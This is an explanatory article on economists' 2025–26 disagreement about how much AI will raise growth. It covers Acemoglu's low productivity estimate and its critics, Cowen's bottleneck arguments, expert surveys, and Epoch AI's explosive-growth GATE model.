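# Economists' doubts in 2025 about explosive AI growth and fast adoption

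## What was in dispute and how to read the forecasts

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and AI researchers published widely differing forecasts of the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on economic growth. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, estimated the gain at a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI released a model of AI and the economy whose default settings produced 30% annual growth in world output. Most other estimates of the gain were between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year.

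The best-known sceptics did not all share the same doubts, and not all of them were economists. Acemoglu doubted that AI would soon do enough of the economy's work, cheaply enough, to matter much. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks highly of the technology. *The Economist* called him "largely bullish about AI" in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen explained that his doubts concern the slow-moving parts of the economy around AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" that organisations need decades to absorb an invention of this kind.

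### Rates, levels and ten-year totals

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and "growth" normally means its yearly percentage rise after inflation. Some of that rise comes from more workers or more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so TFP growth is the part of GDP growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, so unlike TFP, it also rises when firms buy more equipment for each employee.

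The size of a forecast depends partly on which measure it uses. In December 2024, the OECD forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity (TFP) growth, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth (quoted in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a collection of the main estimates). Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, but GDP by 0.93% to 1.16%, because higher productivity draws in investment. He added that this extra GDP does not increase welfare further, since the investment comes out of consumption.

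Changes in a growth rate are measured in percentage points, so growth that goes from 2% to 2.5% a year has risen by half a point. Small differences compound. An economy growing at 2% a year is about 22% larger after ten years. If AI adds 0.064 points a year, which is Acemoglu's TFP figure, GDP ends the decade about 0.6% higher than it would have been. An extra 0.5 points a year leaves it about 5% higher. At 30% growth a year, the economy is almost fourteen times as large after ten years.

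An extra half a percentage point of annual growth still matters over a lifetime, as Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023). In his example, American income per head rises from about $80,000 to about $215,000 after fifty years of 2% growth, and to almost $275,000 at 2.5%.

The most common mistake in reading these forecasts is to compare a ten-year total with a yearly rate. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that American GDP has grown about 3% annually since 1947, then gives Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Both statements are accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that AI would add a third or a half to normal growth. The 1.1% to 1.6% should be compared with 34%, the total growth from ten years at 3%.

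Even a careful survey can confuse a yearly rate with a ten-year total. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years (the figure in his working paper, which he later lowered to 0.66%) with a scenario of 18% growth a year and calls this a 25-fold difference. That number comes from dividing the yearly rate by the ten-year total. If both figures are converted to yearly rates, the gap is about 250-fold.

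### Why some researchers expected explosive growth

In this debate, "explosive growth" means that world output in a single year exceeds 130% of its highest previous level, a threshold set by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI. Growth above 30% is roughly ten times the recent rate and, if sustained, would double output in under three years. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes growth that only recovers losses from a disaster.

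*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) begins its case for explosive growth with a limit on ordinary growth. A country can put part of its output back into factories and machines, but it cannot build human workers that way. Machines therefore accumulate faster than people, and each extra machine adds less output. In one simple model from the paper, output is A × L⁰·⁷ × K⁰·³, where L is labour, K is capital and A is productivity. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23%, whereas doubling both machines and workers doubles it.

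If AI systems could do whatever human workers do, the economy could add labour much as it adds machines, by making more chips and running more copies of the software. Reinvested output would then expand the workforce as well as the stock of machines, and together they would produce more output to reinvest, without a shortage of people slowing the process.

How fast AI would make the economy grow depends on what an AI worker costs and what share of output the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would exceed 30% a year, even without technological progress, if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 multiplied by the savings rate to the power 10/7. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, growth would pass 30% in any economy that saves at least a fifth of its output, as Western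 countries have often done. This result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which assumes software as efficient as the brain and as productive as the average American worker.

Ideas strengthen the argument because any number of people can use the same one, such as a rule of calculus or a programming language, without using it up. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it doubles its existing production and also has twice the resources for research, which produces ideas everyone can use. Output therefore more than doubles, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. New ideas become harder to find over time, but Erdil and Besiroglu argued that, on the best available estimate, this happens too slowly to cancel the effect.

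Under the same theory, electricity and computers never set off an explosion because they replaced workers in particular tasks, while the total supply of workers still depended on births. The economist Matt Clancy was unconvinced. In his 2023 debate with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection*, he pointed out that machines had been taking over human tasks for a century while American growth per head stayed near 2% a year. He sketched an explanation in which machines each year take over 1% of the tasks that innovation requires, and the people they free move to the remaining tasks. But innovation also gets 1% harder each year, so the two effects cancel. To break this pattern, AI would have to automate tasks much faster than past machines did, or automate all of them.

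Besiroglu largely accepted that condition but argued that AI could meet it, because investors can expand computing power far faster than anyone can train engineers. He put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI could do nearly everything people do, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80% likely to arrive this century. Multiplying his two estimates gives a 52% chance of explosive growth, which fits the "about even" odds by 2100 in his paper with Erdil. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of 30% growth in the 2030s.

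### The forecasts side by side

The table gives eight estimates as yearly figures. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, used Acemoglu's framework but counted about twice as much of the economy as open to AI. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Cowen's entry is his "best guess" from 2023. In the description of a later keynote, reprinted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), growth rises from about 2% to about 2.5%, the top of his earlier range. The other five rows come from Cunningham's collection. They include work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI takes over all work within twenty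 years.

| Date | Author | Measure | Yearly effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Acemoglu | US TFP, average over ten years | +0.064 points |
| September 2025 | Arnon, Penn Wharton | US TFP, average to 2035 | about +0.15 points |
| December 2024 | OECD | US TFP | +0.25 to 0.6 points |
| August 2023 | Cowen | US growth rate | +0.25 to 0.5 points |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Aggregate productivity | +0.68 to 1.3 points |
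| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity, after widespread adoption | just under +1.5 points |
| March 2024 | Korinek and Suh | Output growth under full automation | 18% in total |
| March 2025 | Epoch AI | World output growth by 2035, default settings | 30% in total |

The last two rows are total growth rates, while the others are additions to growth that would have happened anyway. Cunningham lists those two under "annual excess growth", although his own summaries describe them as totals. A difference of a couple of percentage points hardly matters when the forecasts are that high.

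The timing matters more. Arnon's yearly effect starts at 0.01 points in 2025, peaks at 0.2 in 2032 and then fades to a little under 0.04, so his average is not a steady yearly rate. Goldman Sachs's ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI, whenever that is. Korinek and Suh's 18% looks like the growth rate their hypothetical economy eventually reaches, because Acemoglu cites their baseline as a doubling of GDP in ten years, which takes only about 7% a year. Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, said he did not personally expect the United States to average 30% growth over the next ten years: "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

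The low and high rows also describe different kinds of AI. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would transform science, which he thought unlikely on a large scale within ten years, and Arnon said his projection leaves out AI's effect on innovation. The explosive forecasts are about AI that can replace all kinds of workers, including researchers. Someone could therefore accept both Acemoglu's number for the tools of 2024 and Besiroglu's odds for the rest of the century.

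### How typical the sceptics were

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026; National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046) provides the fullest evidence on what economists in general expected. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists studied growth and technology or the economics of AI. Only two came from the survey's category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, so the phrase "leading economists" in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title as the paper, somewhat overstates the sample's prominence. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited,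 so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

The median economist expected American GDP to grow 2.5% a year in both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, close to the 2.4% average of the five years before the forecast. Government and private forecasters typically expected slower growth, about 2% in the medium run and 1.7% further out.

They also forecast growth on the assumption that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was only 3.3% growth around 2030 and 3.5% around 2050. The AI professionals forecast 5.3% around 2050, still far below 30%.

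On these numbers, Cowen was close to the middle of the profession and Acemoglu was near its cautious edge. The median economist expected TFP growth of 1.2% a year by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, up from about 1%. Karger and colleagues read the difference as a modest acceleration from AI. If they are right, the acceleration by 2030 is already several times Acemoglu's 0.064 points. The economists' written reasons were also closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than to Acemoglu's arithmetic. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

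The Forecasting Research Institute runs a second survey, a standing panel of economists, computer scientists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers, and also questions superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, contains no growth forecasts. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

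Those dates deserve some caution, because AI was already progressing faster than the panel expected on a nearer-term question. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably finish software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's GDP forecasts from its June and July round. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and put the chance of growth of 10% or more at one in ten.

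Economists' disagreement about long-run growth comes more from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy than from different expectations about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues found this by splitting the spread of long-run forecasts into a part due to each. When told to assume the same very capable AI, the median economist still allowed for anything from 1% to 7% growth in 2050.

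## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end of the range. It is the easiest to check, because he got it by multiplying four published numbers. A critic can dispute one of the numbers or point to something the multiplication leaves out. Acemoglu circulated a first draft of the paper in April 2024 and a revision in May, and published the final version in an issue of *Economic Policy* dated 2025.

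### The task model and Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu models the economy as a series of tasks that produce one final good. People do some of the tasks, and capital, which includes machines and software, does the rest. AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks from people or by helping people do them faster. It can also create new tasks and improve work that machines already do, such as automated IT security. He calls this improvement the "deepening" of automation. His estimate counts only the gains from AI taking over tasks and helping workers.

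To get from savings on single tasks to a figure for the whole economy, he uses a version of Hulten's theorem. It holds that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping made up 2% of GDP and new software cut its cost by 10%, the economy could produce the same bookkeeping and have 0.2% of its resources left over for something else. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives the formula:

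TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

### How the inputs multiply to 0.66%

To estimate the share of tasks AI would affect, Acemoglu began with the share that were exposed, meaning that AI could do them or substantially speed them up, whether or not using it would be worth the cost. He used ratings of the activities in each American occupation that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had produced with help from OpenAI's GPT-4 model. He weighted the occupations by their share of total wages and found that 20% of American labour tasks were exposed.

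Using AI also costs money, and for some exposed tasks it costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had studied this for computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that it would pay for itself in 23% of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied their 23% to all kinds of AI. Multiplying it by the 20% of tasks that are exposed, he estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

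Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving comes from two experiments published in 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to professionals doing writing tasks and measured a gain of 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a gain of 14% among customer-service agents who had an AI assistant. The average, 27%, is a saving on labour, which is only part of a task's cost. Acemoglu put labour's share at 0.535 in the industries concerned, which reduces the overall saving to 14.4%.

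Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, the total TFP gain over ten years. The April draft used a labour share of 0.57, which gave an overall saving of 15.4% and a TFP gain of 0.71%.

Acemoglu also tried more generous inputs. He added an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues in which programmers gained 56%, and he separately allowed for cheaper computer chips. The total stayed around 0.9%.

### Hard-to-learn tasks and the step to GDP

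Acemoglu suspected that even 0.66% was too high, because the early experiments tested work that is easy for AI to learn. A programmer, for example, can run code and see at once whether it works. In other jobs, good decisions depend heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success, so AI has to learn mainly by copying people who do similar work.

He estimated that at most 73% of the exposed tasks were easy in this sense. For the other 27% of tasks, he assumed a labour saving of 7%, about a quarter of the 27% saving on easy tasks. This lowers the average labour saving to about 22% and the TFP gain to 0.53%. He called these assumptions speculative.

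Acemoglu's GDP forecast of 0.93% to 1.16% assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the gain is 1.4% to 1.56%.

Acemoglu preferred the lower range because companies that use generative AI do not seem to need huge investments. He left out spending by the makers of AI models, which has since become enormous. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the data-centre buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year. That is a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. Later events may therefore have weakened the step from TFP to GDP more than any other part of his estimate.

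### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), the French economists Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research. They estimated that AI would raise productivity by 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

| Input | Acemoglu, published version | Aghion and Bunel | Effect on the result |
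|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | × 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | × 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | × 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.535 | 0.57 | × 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | × 10.3 |

Aghion and Bunel's change to exposure matters most and has the weakest support. Their 60% figure comes from a study that rated the abilities workers need, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks. Another study that rated individual tasks found 18.5% exposure in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's 20%. Aghion and Bunel also acknowledged that their source gives no share of GDP, so they had to assume that exposed work is not concentrated in a few industries. With exposure at 20% and their other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 points a year, which is still more than three times Acemoglu's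 result.

Aghion and Bunel had a better case on profitability. Svanberg's 23% is the share of exposed tasks in which AI was profitable at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. If that continued, AI would be profitable in about half of exposed tasks after ten years, and a yearly fall of 50% would bring the share to about 80%. Replacing the 23% share with 50% in Acemoglu's formula, with nothing else changed, raises his total from 0.66% to 1.4%. Svanberg's estimate was for computer vision, and Aghion and Bunel also doubted that this was a good guide to generative AI, which they expected to develop faster.

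Their 40% labour saving includes the programming experiment, which Acemoglu left out of his main estimate because its gains seemed less likely to apply widely. They also used 25% for customer service, because the agents' gain rose from 14% in the first month to 25–30% later.

Aghion and Bunel's results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year across the studies they considered reasonable. Forecasters who use the formula have to state their assumptions, but in 2024 there was too little research to tell which assumptions were right. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* also started from task-level gains and exposure, then added likely adoption rates and the links between industries. Its result fell between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's.

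Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate of AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. American labour productivity growth rose by 0.8 percentage points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, and European growth rose by 1.3 points as electricity spread in the 1920s. This method avoids the uncertain inputs but assumes that AI will matter about as much as computers or electricity did, which is itself in dispute.

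### When the gains are large

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, and Acemoglu's inputs imply a small one. The theorem becomes less accurate if AI makes some tasks much cheaper. Suppose the affected 4.6% of the economy became free. If every other task were still necessary in the same proportions, output could rise by only about 4.8%, because people would still have to do the other 95.4% of the work. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, review cycles and court dates.

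The gain could be much larger if cheap tasks can replace expensive ones. People would then do more of the tasks AI does well, so those tasks would make up a larger share of the economy, and a calculation that uses their original share would underestimate the gain. A larger cost saving therefore does not settle the argument either way without some view of how far tasks can replace one another or depend on one another.

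### What the estimate leaves out

In his April 2024 response to Acemoglu on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen called the method itself "misleading altogether". A product that does not exist yet has, in effect, an infinite price, because nobody can buy it. When it arrives, the benefit can be far greater than a modest saving on something people already buy, although this depends on how good the existing substitutes were. Acemoglu's model has only one final good, so it cannot capture such gains. It also leaves out the gain when AI helps the best firms drive the least productive out of business, which Cowen compared to the effect of international trade.

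Cowen did not offer his own calculation in that post, but he called a rise of 0.71 percentage points in TFP plausible. He apparently meant a yearly rate, which would be ten times the draft's figure. He also conceded that the optimists had not demonstrated large gains.

Acemoglu said he left new tasks out of his estimate because they are hard to measure, because the technology industry was paying more attention to automation and online advertising, and because useful new tasks might require new institutions and regulation. Cowen pointed out that none of these reasons means the gains from new tasks would be small.

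The new tasks Acemoglu put numbers on were harmful ones, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising. He drew on a study of Instagram and TikTok, which found that users would pay to keep their accounts while others have them but would prefer that nobody had one. In his reading, social media brings in about $53 per user each month and does $19 worth of harm. From this he sketched a case in which AI raises GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by 0.72%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gave no evidence that AI's new products would resemble social media. Removing these harms would not change his main estimate of 0.66%, which does not include them.

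The essay also criticizes Acemoglu for leaving out the deepening of automation, in which machines get better at jobs they already do. He left it out because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. But the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, also helps to steer cars, train robots and detect credit card fraud. According to the essay, growth in the age of electricity and cheap steel came mostly from improvements to processes that machines already performed.

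Work by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti suggests that this omission is serious. When automation proceeds gradually, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than people do. In their historical estimates, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster. At that pace, if nothing else changed, a task would cost about a quarter less ten years after the switch, which is close to Acemoglu's 27% labour saving. His figure is therefore plausible for machines that improve at an ordinary pace, but too low if AI improves much faster than past machines.

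*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a similar point about exposure, noting that Acemoglu applied ratings and experiments from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a whole decade. Few people rating jobs in 2018 would have listed graphic design or creative writing as exposed to AI, yet within a few years both ranked near the top.

The largest omission from Acemoglu's estimate may be faster science, which he did not expect within the ten years it covers. Cowen replied that the paper would still have misled its readers if the gains arrived in years ten to fifteen, and he asked whether better software engineering already counted as new science.

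### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has changed his mind only a little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that he still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over ten years, the April draft's figure after the adjustment for hard tasks. Acemoglu said very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially everything people do). He doubted that it was near, because current models still perform badly on too many parts of real work.

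Cowen pressed Acemoglu in an interview recorded in July, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu said models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but the applications that would bring them into ordinary businesses had developed "pretty sluggishly". He would now revise his numbers up "a little bit, but not radically". He was less sure about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He said it would be a game-changer if they helped produce ready-made applications for small and medium-sized firms within two or three years.

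Cowen then asked whether it was reasonable to expect half a percentage point of extra productivity growth, since the computer boom of 1995 to 1998 had brought at least that much. Acemoglu answered that those years followed two decades of investment, and that growth over the whole period from the mid-1970s to 2008 was not especially fast. He expected the same pattern from 2024 to 2034, with one or two very good years and modest growth otherwise. A single strong year would therefore not refute his estimate, but several in a row would be hard to reconcile with it.

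In the same conversation, Acemoglu said that AI would contribute both by cutting the cost of existing work and by doing new things. This view brings him closer to Cowen on how AI could matter, although they still disagree about how much to expect. Acemoglu's published figure covers only the cost savings.

### Data-centre spending and measured productivity

Acemoglu's forecast is about the productivity gain from using AI. By late 2026 AI was plainly affecting American GDP, but mostly through spending. Building a data centre adds to demand for construction, equipment and electricity even if AI doesn't help anyone who uses it work faster.

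Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect of spending on the AI buildout. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment and imports do not count towards GDP. Rising share prices also made households wealthier and more willing to spend. He estimated that the buildout and the stock market boom together had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

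The 0.6% is close to Acemoglu's 0.66% only by coincidence. Furman left productivity gains out of his simulation, and much of the extra GDP could vanish if share prices fell, whereas a firm that has learned to do a job more cheaply keeps that knowledge after a crash. Furman thought AI was also beginning to raise productivity, but he called the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve staff similarly judged AI's effect on total productivity growth to be small so far, using evidence up to about June 2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). American productivity had picked up, but they attributed this mostly to causes that began before generative AI spread.

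The Chinese business journalist Feng Difan (2026) reports the size of that pickup in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman calculated that labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently. He guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. If he is right, Acemoglu's estimate already looks too low, because half a point of labour productivity is roughly half of the GDP gain he expected by 2034, and most of the decade is still to come. But Furman's figure is an informed guess about a small part of a noisy series, and some of the gain may reflect new equipment rather than higher TFP.

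Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that TFP did not explain the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 labour productivity growth slowed and, by his calculation, TFP fell. This is evidence against a large gain from AI so far, but it is an imperfect test of AI's effect. When firms install a lot of equipment before they have learned to use it, capital rises ahead of output, and measured TFP can fall for a time.

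Evidence from individual workers is more favourable. In a February interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), the Harvard economist David Deming discussed research suggesting that generative AI had already raised American labour productivity. Furman says little of this shows up in national figures because firms are at very different stages. Most hardly use AI. Some have hired people to experiment with it but have not yet produced more, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He expects the others to catch up, and his best guess is that American labour productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. That is far more than Acemoglu forecast, but still well below the 10% growth that Furman said some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

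## Tyler Cowen's bottlenecks and Epoch AI's growth model

Cowen set out his doubts in nine points in his February 2025 post. Acemoglu's forecast depends on how much work AI can do cheaply, but Cowen's doubts would remain even if AI could do far more than Acemoglu expected.

### Why better AI might add little

Cowen's first point was the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending and so hold back total growth. When televisions become cheaper to make, households spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things like schooling and nursing, where productivity barely rises. If half of the economy grows by 10% a year and the other half not at all, total growth is 5%. If falling prices then shrink the fast half to a quarter of spending, total growth drops to 2.5%, even though the fast sectors are improving as quickly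 as before. Cowen thinks a big part of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises. He expects these sectors to adopt AI slowly, and suggested convincing people in AI of this by taking them to a Faculty Senate meeting.

Cowen's second point was that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets more productive. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drugs. AI could help by proposing drugs that fail less often in trials, but having more ideas would no longer matter much. He added that many bottlenecks, such as energy shortages and employees who hate AI, have nothing to do with regulation. In a passage reproduced on Marginal Revolution, he told *The Economist* in July 2025 that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other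 factors bind you".

The O-ring model is a more extreme version of the same idea. It is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. In the model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of all the others. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, only 35% of the products work. Perfecting nine of the steps raises this only to 90%, because the tenth still fails 10% of the time.

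Cowen used a simpler version in which the worst performer sets the level for everyone, as when a basketball team keeps shooting over its opponent's weakest defender. He expected that wherever AI does well, people would soon become the worst performers, so much of a better model's extra intelligence would be wasted on them. He also noted that wages rise only modestly with IQ, which suggests that adding intelligence does not raise output dramatically.

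This argument applies only while people remain part of the process, because a fully automated process would have no human weak link. The economist Andrey Fradkin said in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode he recorded with Seth Benzell, that AI could take over every task in a particular production process long before it can do every task in the economy.

### Past patterns and the half-point guess

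The slow sectors, the drug approvals and the weak links are all mechanisms that would keep better AI from raising output as much as one might think, and someone can check whether each still holds. Cowen's other arguments rest mostly on past patterns. New technologies have usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expected, although he thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did. North American growth has also seldom been far from 2% a year, through all the changes since 1600.

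Cowen admits that he cannot explain why growth has been so smooth. He concludes only that nobody who has not solved the puzzle should be confident in a forecast far from 2%. That warning seems fair, but it gives little reason to think that AI will or won't break the pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu have a reason to think it could, since no earlier technology let the economy manufacture its own workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, took the opposite starting point and modelled AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They left open whether constant growth should be expected to continue.

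Cowen called his estimate of half a percentage point a year "very much a guess", and he did not calculate it from any of these arguments. He also distrusts the standard growth models that might produce a better number, because he thinks AI is only partly like extra labour, extra capital or higher TFP. He compared AI to Star Trek technology falling into the backyard, and said the real question is how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do.

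He was still giving the same number at a conference in New York in May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). Cowen estimated there that 40% to 50% of American GDP, including government, universities, healthcare and nonprofits, would be "very slow to adjust". That share alone does not explain his forecast, because if half of the economy stood still and the other half grew by 20% a year, total growth would start at 10%. His forecast therefore also requires the responsive half to change fairly slowly, or its share of spending to shrink quickly.

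### How tightly a bottleneck binds

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce task limits output. The illustrative example that follows uses Epoch AI's default substitution parameter, ρ = −0.65, which gives an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.6.

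Suppose the economy begins with one unit of every task. If y is the amount of each task, total output is:

output = (average of y^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, y^ρ shrinks towards zero as y grows, so a task that AI makes free and unlimited adds nothing to the average. If this happens to 30% of tasks, the average falls to 0.7 and output rises to 0.7^(1/−0.65), about 1.7 times its old level. Better AI can't raise output beyond that limit. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 43% more labour and the limit rises to about 2.5 times the old level.

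| Share of tasks automated | Limit if displaced workers stay idle | Limit if they move to other tasks | Yearly growth if output reaches the lower limit in 5 years | The same over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 24% | 5% |
| 90% | 35 times | 350 times | 103% | 19% |

Bottlenecks cap the level of output, but growth on the way to the cap can be very fast. Even the lowest limit in the table means growth of almost 12% a year if the economy reaches it in five years. Spread over twenty years, the same gain would amount to good but ordinary growth. Cowen's case therefore depends at least as much on slow adopters as on weak links.

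The example also gives some support to his claim about wasted intelligence. If AI makes the automated 30% of tasks ten times more plentiful and displaced workers stay idle, output rises to 1.5 times its old level. An unlimited supply would add only another 15%.

The calculation leaves out buildings and ordinary machines. In the simple model described earlier, where labour has an exponent of 0.7, the lowest limit would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.7 until firms had built more buildings and machines.

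### How GATE turns investment into growth

Epoch AI's model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), combines this kind of bottleneck with the development of AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop that begins with investment in chips, data centres, and research that improves hardware and software. This investment produces "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

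Some of that compute trains AI models, and more training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. At the default settings, AI and other computing can already do 10% of tasks in 2025. Doing all of them takes a training run about 60 billion times larger than the largest one at the time, counting gains from better software. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks while people do the others. Their combined work, together with capital and natural resources, produces output. Part of that output pays for more compute, which again goes to training and digital workers.

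In Epoch AI's model, a single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions. The planner knows how much computing power each stage of automation will take and chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

Epoch AI reported in its launch post, *GATE* (2025), that modeled growth during automation ran at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In June, Potlogea and Ho reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passed 30% a year when AI had automated 50% to 70% of tasks. The researchers had expected explosive growth, but they had not expected growth to rise so early.

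This is less surprising given the worked example, in which automating 30% of tasks lets output rise to 2.5 times its old level if workers can move. An economy that made that gain in five years would grow about 20% a year.

Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to slow growth in the model. AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, so they invested less. Investors thought there was an even chance that AI would never get past 30% of tasks. Displaced workers did not move to other tasks at all. With all three frictions in place, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, similar to the fastest years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it became explosive near full automation.

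The default settings also produced world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called "extremely unlikely". They wanted readers to ignore GATE's exact numbers and take general lessons from it, mainly that large accelerations happen more easily than sceptics think.

### What economists made of the model

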